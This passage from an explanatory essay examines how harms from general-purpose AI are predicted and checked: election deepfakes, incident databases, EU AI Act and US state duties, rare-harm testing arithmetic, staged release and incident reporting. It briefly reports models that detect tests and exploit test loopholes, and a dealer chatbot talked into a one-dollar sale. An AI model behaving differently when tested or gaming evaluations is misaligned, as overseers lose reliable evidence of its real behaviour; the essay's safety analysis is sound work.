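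Rewarding plausibility may even be a mistake. Before 2025, few people would have found it plausible that a chatbot's compliments could contribute to a psychotic episode, so raters might have given the idea a low score.

### What people outside the field notice

People without technical training may notice different harms than experts do. *Particip-AI* (2024) reports a survey in which 295 Americans imagined uses of AI and the harms that could follow from building or not building them. They mentioned loss of trust in institutions and stalled progress, which the expert lists had covered less fully. Experts more often mentioned environmental harm and the treatment of workers who label data. The answers seem to differ because the two groups were in a position to see different harms.

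*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how 119 AI experts and 1,100 members of the public rated statements about AI in ten years' time. The public gave an average risk rating of 29 per cent to the idea that AI would recognise emotions and empathise with people, while the experts gave it about zero. Given the later lawsuits over emotional attachment to chatbots, the public may have noticed a risk that the experts missed. But this is one of 71 statements, and the experts saw more risk than the public in others, such as AI controlling which messages people receive.

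Researchers can also filter out what lay people know. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) asked participants to say who should act against ten kinds of harm from AI in the media. The participants did not choose the harms, and GPT-4 wrote the scenarios they read. The researchers preferred these scenarios because stories by people tend to mix several harms, which makes a survey harder to analyse. But harms often occur together. A teenager may become attached to a chatbot, sleep badly and stop seeing friends, and a separate scenario for each problem would miss how they reinforce one another.

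The benefit recipients who advised Amsterdam could draw on their own experience of the welfare system, but the developer of a general-purpose model would first have to decide whom to ask.

### The deepfake elections of 2024

The opposite error is a false alarm. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk for the next two years, citing AI and the many elections due. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that 86 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. But their concern was about the next 30 years, so the events of one year could not prove them wrong.

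Some of the feared incidents did occur. That same month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But the Alan Turing Institute later found only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the French and European elections combined. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 political uses of AI from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that most of the deceptive material would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around major elections.

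All these counts are incomplete, since researchers can't see most private messages, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure. The number of fakes is also a poor measure of their effect, because one convincing recording on the eve of a close vote could matter more than a thousand jokes. Still, disruption on the scale many people feared would probably have left clearer evidence.

Precautions may explain part of the difference. In February 2024, 20 technology companies agreed to work against deceptive AI content in elections, and American regulators declared automated calls with AI voices illegal without consent. OpenAI said ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. Many were probably harmless, but the refusals must have stopped some fakes.

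Precautions are unlikely to explain most of it. Anyone with a suitable computer could run a free image model that had no such limits, and from August paying users of X could make pictures of the candidates with Grok. People who wanted to deceive voters also had older methods, such as a real video with a false caption. The forecasters seem to have correctly predicted that people would make political deepfakes but overestimated how much these would add to the lies already in circulation. The warning of widespread disruption was therefore largely a false alarm in 2024, but it may not be for later elections, because the tools have improved a great deal.

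Fraud received less public attention, but fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15 per cent of the incidents that Rao and colleagues analysed, compared with 7 per cent for disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence combined. People who warned about deepfakes correctly identified the technology, but many misjudged who its victims would be.

### Incident databases as a yardstick

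The accuracy of these comparisons depends on the record of harm, and databases differ in what they record. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the AI Incident Database groups public reports by event, while AIAAIC, another collection, also includes controversies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news stories and includes hazards, meaning events that could have led to harm.

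The choice of database can change the result. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gathers 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 come from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and only 47 from the AI Incident Database. A developer's warning about harm to children might therefore be judged exaggerated or well founded depending on which database is used to check it.

All three depend heavily on the press, which favours sudden events with an identifiable victim, and they over-represent large companies in English-speaking countries. Companies seldom fill the gap. They reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings. Slow harms, such as pupils gradually writing less well because a chatbot drafts their essays, are also hard to find because they don't happen on a particular day that a reporter could cover. This may be why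 socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18 per cent of researchers' lists but 4 per cent of incidents, though the researchers may instead have overestimated these harms.

Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database grew from 869 incidents in January 2025 to the 1,405 that *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses. The increase could reflect more harm, more reporters covering AI or more volunteers. The framework sensibly treats its own estimates of harm as lower bounds. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) forecasts around 1,000 incidents and hazards a month by 2030 in its middle scenario. That forecast can eventually be checked, but it doesn't identify which harms a developer should prevent.

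The databases are better suited to testing safeguards against known harms. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether existing filters would have prevented publicly reported failures of language model applications, and found that the filters left a significant gap in protection. A developer could run the same test before every release.

### A test with dated predictions

None of this research has scored specific, dated predictions about particular AI products against what happened later. To do so, researchers could recruit the developers of about 30 products before launch. For each product, three groups would separately write 20 specific predictions each: the developer's staff, a second team using a tool such as Farsight, and a panel of likely users and other affected people. For example, a group might predict that, within a year, more than one in 1,000 adult users will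 say in a random survey that they stopped taking a prescribed medicine on the chatbot's advice. Every group would then give a probability for every prediction on the combined list, so that nobody could gain by choosing easy ones. A fourth group would do the same knowing only the type of product, to show whether knowing its details helps. An outside body would hold the answers. After one and two years, judges who did not know the probabilities would decide which predictions had come true, using surveys, complaints, usage records and press reports. The researchers would calculate each group's Brier score and count the serious harms that nobody had listed. They would also record what the developer had done about each prediction, so that they did not automatically treat a prevented harm as a false alarm.

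The test would work only for fairly common harms. Developers may also refuse to take part because they fear lawsuits. A written estimate that a product has a 30 per cent chance of injuring people would be valuable evidence for anyone who later sued, as the 2012 audit was for the workers at Gebze. A regulator could reduce that fear by keeping individual forecasts confidential and publishing only the scores, but injured people would then lose evidence that might help them.

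## How law and practice assess AI that has no fixed use

No regulator has set up such a test, but the EU's AI Act already requires some companies and public bodies to predict the harm their AI may do. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, explains that the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A model is the trained software, and a system is a product built with it, such as a chatbot. Some organizations that use a system must assess how it may affect people's rights, and developers of the most capable models must assess dangers to society as a whole.

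### What deployers must assess

The deployer's task, which the Act calls a fundamental rights impact assessment, applies only to systems classed as high-risk, mainly because of their use in areas such as hiring, education, policing and public benefits. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the assessment is required of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Other companies are exempt, even if they use AI to choose between job applicants, which is a high-risk use.

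Article 27 requires the deployer to describe how, for how long and how often it will use the system, which groups of people the system may affect, and the specific risks to them. It must also explain how staff will oversee the system and how it will respond if something goes wrong. It must do this before first using the system, send the results to a national authority, and update them if it thinks something has changed. Amsterdam could have provided all of this information for its welfare model. But Article 27 does not require a favourable result, so a deployer could report a serious risk and still start using the system.

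Deployers were due to begin fundamental rights impact assessments in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also lets deployers reuse parts of the data protection assessment that many already carry out. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a standard questionnaire until 15 January 2027 and asks for deployers willing to try it on their own systems. The Commission could learn more from this trial if it asked the volunteers to attach probabilities to their predictions and checked those predictions a year later.

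### What developers must assess

The rules for general-purpose models, which the Omnibus did not postpone, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is in this category. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce risks that could spread widely through society, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

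A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Developers who sign must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, such as those to public health and fundamental rights, but they decide themselves which are systemic. Before release, they send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model.

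The Code also covers what happens after someone identifies a risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and checking that the arrangements work. Developers must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. Rio Tinto might have saved the rock shelters at Juukan Gorge if one manager had owned the risk and been able to stop the blast.

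A developer can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, but following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only official technical standards can do that, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders in which several organisations and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify details such as test results and the computing power a developer used.

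### A city with a chatbot

Suppose that in 2028 a European city puts a general chatbot on its website and invites residents to ask it anything. One company developed both the model and the chatbot. Residents have about 2,000 conversations with it a day. A woman asks whether she can get housing benefit, a tenant asks how to answer an eviction notice, and a widower talks to it every night.

Suppose a city puts a developer's chatbot next to its housing benefit form. The developer does not know this, or that the income limit for the benefit changed in March. The city cannot see how the developer trained the model, how often it failed in tests, or whether last night's update changed its answers. If the chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she earns too much and she never applies, neither the developer nor the city will find out, because the city keeps no record of people who did not apply.

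Whether the city has to assess the chatbot depends largely on how the developer describes it. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system presented as suitable for almost anything as high-risk unless the provider consistently limits its use or excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertisements promote them. The city must therefore carry out an assessment if the developer sets no limits, but if the developer clearly excludes high-risk uses everywhere it describes the chatbot, the chatbot is not high-risk and Article 27 does not apply. A developer that wants to avoid the stricter rules will probably exclude those uses.

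In that case, the duties under the AI Act are as follows.

| What a resident wants | Developer | City |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a biological weapon | Must assess | No duty |
| To know whether she can get housing benefit | No specific duty | No duty |
| Advice on an eviction notice | No specific duty | No duty |
| Company every night | Must assess only if it judges the risk systemic | No duty |

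The city may still need a data protection assessment, but that deals more with how residents' personal data is handled than with whether the advice is right.

If the city started using the chatbot to decide who gets housing benefit, it would be changing the system's purpose, and the Act would treat the city as the provider of a high-risk system, with far heavier duties. The Omnibus normally requires the original provider to help by handing over technical documents, disclosing known failures and giving access for tests, but a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use is exempt. The exemption is fair to a company whose customer ignored its instructions, but it can leave the city without information it needs to meet its new duties.

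The two would also have different supervisors. The AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, while a national authority supervises the city. If that authority suspects a problem with the chatbot itself, it can ask the AI Office to look into it, which has up to four months to say whether it will act.

### Laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed laws regulating developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 2027. Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028.

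These laws would do little for the woman who missed her housing benefit. California counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a thousand separate injuries a day would not qualify. Another California law, SB 243, is more relevant to the widower. It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law requires a safeguard against a known harm, whether or not the company predicted it.

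### An assessment of the whole technology

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) covers generative AI as a whole instead of one product. The consultancy examined suppliers of training data, developers of the underlying models, developers who build products on those models, deployers, and individual users. It drew on published research, interviews and its own unpublished assessments of particular products.

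BSR applied the usual tests of severity but could say little about how many people a harm would affect, except that the number would almost always be very large. How serious a harm is, and whether it can be remedied, depends on the situation, so BSR discussed severity only in general terms. For example, a wrong dose in a chatbot's answer is trivial if a pharmacist spots it but may be fatal if a parent follows it. BSR also considered analyzing likelihood less informative here than for a specific product, though it noted that bad actors were certain to try to exploit the technology.

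The resulting findings are hard to test. BSR states, for instance, that minorities are more likely to suffer from discriminatory output and that women and children are more likely to appear in fake intimate images. Both statements are plausible, but a city official could not use them to decide whether to put a chatbot next to a benefits form. BSR was more specific about Myanmar, where it knew the country, the product and who was threatening whom.

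The assessment is more useful for identifying who can prevent a harm. To stop a chatbot from producing hate speech, one company may have to clean the training data, another to retrain the model and a third to change the product's filters. Deployers are best placed to notice problems but may lack the skills to fix them. BSR also recommends that when several companies must act together to remedy a harm, one of them should be the single point of contact. Otherwise, the city and the developer could each refer the woman to the other.

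BSR argues that developers of the underlying models can add only a limited number of general safeguards, because content that is harmful in one setting may be acceptable in another. This is reasonable, since a nurse may need a description of an overdose that a chatbot should not give to a teenager. The argument also suits several large developers in BSR's network, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. These companies could still test their models for common uses and tell deployers where the models fail.

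### The arithmetic of rare harms

Testing a model on a great many conversations is a poor way to discover harms that nobody has listed when those harms are rare and the product is very popular.

Suppose a chatbot does serious harm in one conversation out of 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the harm. The developer would need to test about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If the public then has 100 million conversations with the chatbot a day, the harm will occur about 1,000 times daily.

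| Test conversations | Chance of missing the harm | Daily harms that a clean test cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | Under 0.01% | 300 |

The last column gives the highest number of daily harms consistent with a test that found none, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. A developer that ran 10,000 conversations without finding a problem can't rule out 30,000 harms a day.

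Someone also has to recognise the harm. Reading 300,000 conversations at one minute each would take one person about three years of full-time work. A second AI model could read them much faster, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would produce about 300 false alarms along with the three or so real cases.

A developer needs far fewer test conversations if it knows where to look. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is with a person in crisis, and the chatbot does harm in one in 100 of these. The overall rate is still one in 100,000. But a developer that tests only conversations with people in crisis needs about 300 of them, rather than 300,000 conversations of all kinds, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the harm. This is the best argument for listing possible harms, even incompletely, though a list does not help with a harm that nobody has thought of.

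### When tests do not resemble real use

These calculations assume that the test conversations are like a random sample of real ones, which is impossible before release. Testers tend to write short exchanges about problems they have imagined. The widower's conversations may go on for months, and the danger may appear only after the chatbot has learned a great deal about him, in which case even a million short tests would not reveal it.

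A model may also behave differently during a test than in real use. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so "dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment". If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will make developers more confident without showing them how it behaves in real use.

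Bengio and colleagues also report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Acting without proof of the danger was sensible for a harm so severe, but a developer could not do the same for every danger it had failed to rule out and still release a useful product.

### Narrowing the permitted uses

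A deployer can make an open-ended system easier to assess by restricting it. A city, for example, could limit its chatbot to questions about parking, waste collection and housing benefit, have it answer only from the city's own web pages, and pass all other questions to staff. The city could then compare several hundred of the chatbot's answers on each subject with its caseworkers' answers.

New York City's chatbot for business owners suggests how much testing an AI system for its intended use can reveal before launch. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal. The reporters found the errors by asking ordinary questions. The city could have asked similar questions before launch because it knew what the chatbot was for.

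Restrictions do not always work. In December 2023, visitors to a Californian car dealer's website got its ChatGPT-based chatbot to write computer code and agree to sell a car for one dollar. A restricted chatbot still contains a general model, so the city would have to test whether residents can get past the limits. Restrictions that exist only in a contract are even weaker, as Microsoft found when an Israeli military unit stored intercepted calls on the company's servers.

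The Omnibus shows how a law can require a technical restriction. For a general image model, the ban on fake intimate images applies if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent them. The lawmakers mention filters, training the model to refuse, and detecting abuse. Providers don't have to foresee every way someone might misuse the model, but they must correct misuse that people observe or report.

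Restrictions can also leave residents without help. The tenant might have received good advice from the chatbot about his eviction notice, and the city's staff may not answer before his deadline. The city should compare the chatbot's errors with the help residents would otherwise get, which may be none.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can release a system to a small group first and widen access if nothing goes wrong. Microsoft did this with its Bing chatbot in February 2023. Within days, early users reported that it insulted people, and it told a New York Times columnist to leave his wife. Microsoft found that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the chatbot. It also wrote that people were using the chatbot for social entertainment, which the company "didn't fully envision". Ten days after launch, Microsoft limited each session to five questions.

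The small release revealed an unexpected use and how long conversations ran before they went wrong, and Microsoft could respond before most of the public had access. But a staged release helps only if someone reads the complaints from one stage before starting the next, and there had apparently been an earlier warning. In November 2022, a user of a trial version complained on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot was rude.

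OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an early language model, is harder to judge. Fearing that people would use it to mass-produce false news, the company published four versions of increasing size between February and November 2019. It reported no strong evidence of misuse before it released the largest. The delay may have given others time to prepare, or the original warning may have been a false alarm. Each stage was irreversible, because OpenAI could not recall a model once people had downloaded it.

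Enthusiasts who join a waiting list for early access are probably less likely than the general public to be confused, very young or in crisis. A developer would learn more by choosing the first users at random from adults who agree to take part and keeping a comparison group on the old version. As the GPT-4o update showed, the developer must also measure something better than whether those users like the new model.

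### Monitoring use without reading everyone's conversations

After release, a developer can find out what people do with its model, but reading their conversations can intrude on their privacy. Anthropic tried to reduce this conflict with a tool called Clio, described in a 2024 paper. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. The tool then groups similar summaries, names each group and discards groups that are too small. Staff see descriptions such as "advice on job interviews" instead of the conversations.

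Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used Claude to mass-produce spam for search engines, although each conversation looked harmless on its own. In 2025 Anthropic used it to estimate that 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude involved emotional support, personal advice or companionship. A developer with such a figure knows to test for emotional harm, even if it never marketed the model for those uses.

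The privacy protection also makes rare harms harder to find. In a sample of a million conversations, a harm that occurs once in 100,000 would appear about ten times, and the tool might discard a group that small or merge it into a larger one. Developers can partly solve this by adding detectors for known dangers. Neither method works for customers whose data the developer cannot see.

### Reporting incidents

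Many harms leave no trace in a conversation, so developers also need reports from users, families, doctors and deployers. Under the Code of Practice, a developer must send the AI Office a first report if its model may have contributed to a serious incident. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people's health or rights.

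The Commission has begun to follow up. Uuk reports that in November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. The last question may be the most useful, because an incident report helps prevent further harm only if the company uses it to change its next assessment.

Medicine has much more experience with this approach. In 1998 American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed a rare blockage of the bowel, a rate not significantly higher than in the comparison group. The manufacturer listed the blockage as a possible side effect. By July 1999 a national reporting system had received 15 reports of it, and health officials suspended use of the vaccine.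 Later studies put the extra risk at about one infant in 10,000. Trials of the next two rotavirus vaccines each included more than 60,000 infants.

The system worked even though most side effects go unreported. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that typically 94 per cent of adverse drug reactions did not reach the authorities. The city's chatbot has about 730,000 conversations a year, so a harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would affect about seven people a year. If residents reported harms at the same rate, the city would receive roughly one report every two years. If 100 such cities pooled their reports, they would receive nearly one a week. A shared database would therefore help cities far more than separate complaint lines, but the AI Act does not require them to contribute to one if their chatbots are not high-risk.

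Doctors also have an easier task in detecting harm, because they know who received a vaccine and when, and a blocked bowel is a clear diagnosis. A coroner may never learn that someone who died had used a chatbot, and nobody is likely to report that a resident did not apply for a benefit.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Reports and measurements can accumulate for years without anyone acting on them, as happened at Facebook. One remedy is to decide before release what will trigger a new assessment or a withdrawal. The AI Act has a weak version of this, since the deployer updates its assessment when it "considers" that something has changed. The Code of Practice goes further by requiring developers to define when they will test a model again, such as after a set time, at a new stage of training or when user access widens.

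The Omnibus also makes significant design changes a trigger. High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt from most of them until such a change, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. This makes sense for a machine that stays the same for ten years, but a chatbot's developer may update it every few weeks and will have a reason to argue that no single update is significant.

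A good trigger is specific enough that people cannot argue about whether it has been met. The city could have its caseworkers check 500 of the chatbot's answers about housing benefit each month, and stop it answering questions on that subject if ten or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 1 per cent, caseworkers would find that many wrong answers by chance in about one month out of 30. If it is 4 per cent, they would almost certainly find that many in any given month. The city could also require a new check after every update, and an immediate halt after a death or serious injury that the chatbot may have contributed to.

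Few companies have published precise triggers of this kind and then reached them, so we have little direct evidence of how well they work for AI. The GPT-4o update suggests they are worth trying, because OpenAI had not decided in advance how much weight to give its testers' doubts when the numbers were favourable.

Taking a product out of use can also do harm. When RotaShield left the market, rotavirus was killing several hundred thousand children a year, mostly in poor countries, where the vaccine might have prevented far more deaths than it caused. The next rotavirus vaccines arrived only in the mid-2000s. The city should therefore decide beforehand what residents will use instead, and switch off only the part of the chatbot that has failed.

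### Learning from the first people harmed

Except for limits on use, these methods have a serious weakness in that they usually reveal a harm only after someone has suffered it. Users of a new chatbot have seldom agreed to take part in an experiment, and most do not know that they are among the first users. Volunteers in a drug trial give consent, doctors monitor them, and an ethics committee has approved the plan. It is hard to justify giving people who talk to a chatbot about suicide less protection than people who test a skin cream.

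The reply is that testing before release can't find every harm, so some people will suffer under any system that allows AI releases, but a developer can change how many. Suppose again that the harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations and one victim in 20 reports it. The company recognises the problem after ten reports and needs five days to withdraw the model.

| | Full release | Release to 1 per cent |
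|---|---|---|
| Conversations a day | 100 million | 1 million |
| People harmed before the tenth report | 200 | 200 |
| People harmed while the company responds | 5,000 | 50 |
| Total | 5,200 | 250 |

In both cases, about 200 people come to harm before the tenth report, because that number depends only on the share of victims who report. The small release takes 20 days to reach that point and the full release about five hours. But the full release harms 100 times as many people while the company responds. Making problems easier to report would reduce the harm before the tenth report, and withdrawing the system faster would reduce the harm after it.

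This reply is convincing for harms that are individually limited and that someone can stop, but it fails for a catastrophe such as an engineered epidemic, where the first incident could be enormous. For those dangers, developers have to rely on assessment before release, however imperfect, and the Code and the state laws are right to concentrate on them. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed.

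Even for lesser harms, the reply does not justify the lack of consent. A developer could tell early users that they are testing a new version, exclude children, offer quick access to a person, and compensate anyone the model injures. It should also first run the tests that past incidents suggest, so that nobody suffers a harm already known from earlier cases. Because dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop, the developer would need to keep following some early users, with their permission, long after releasing the model to everyone else.
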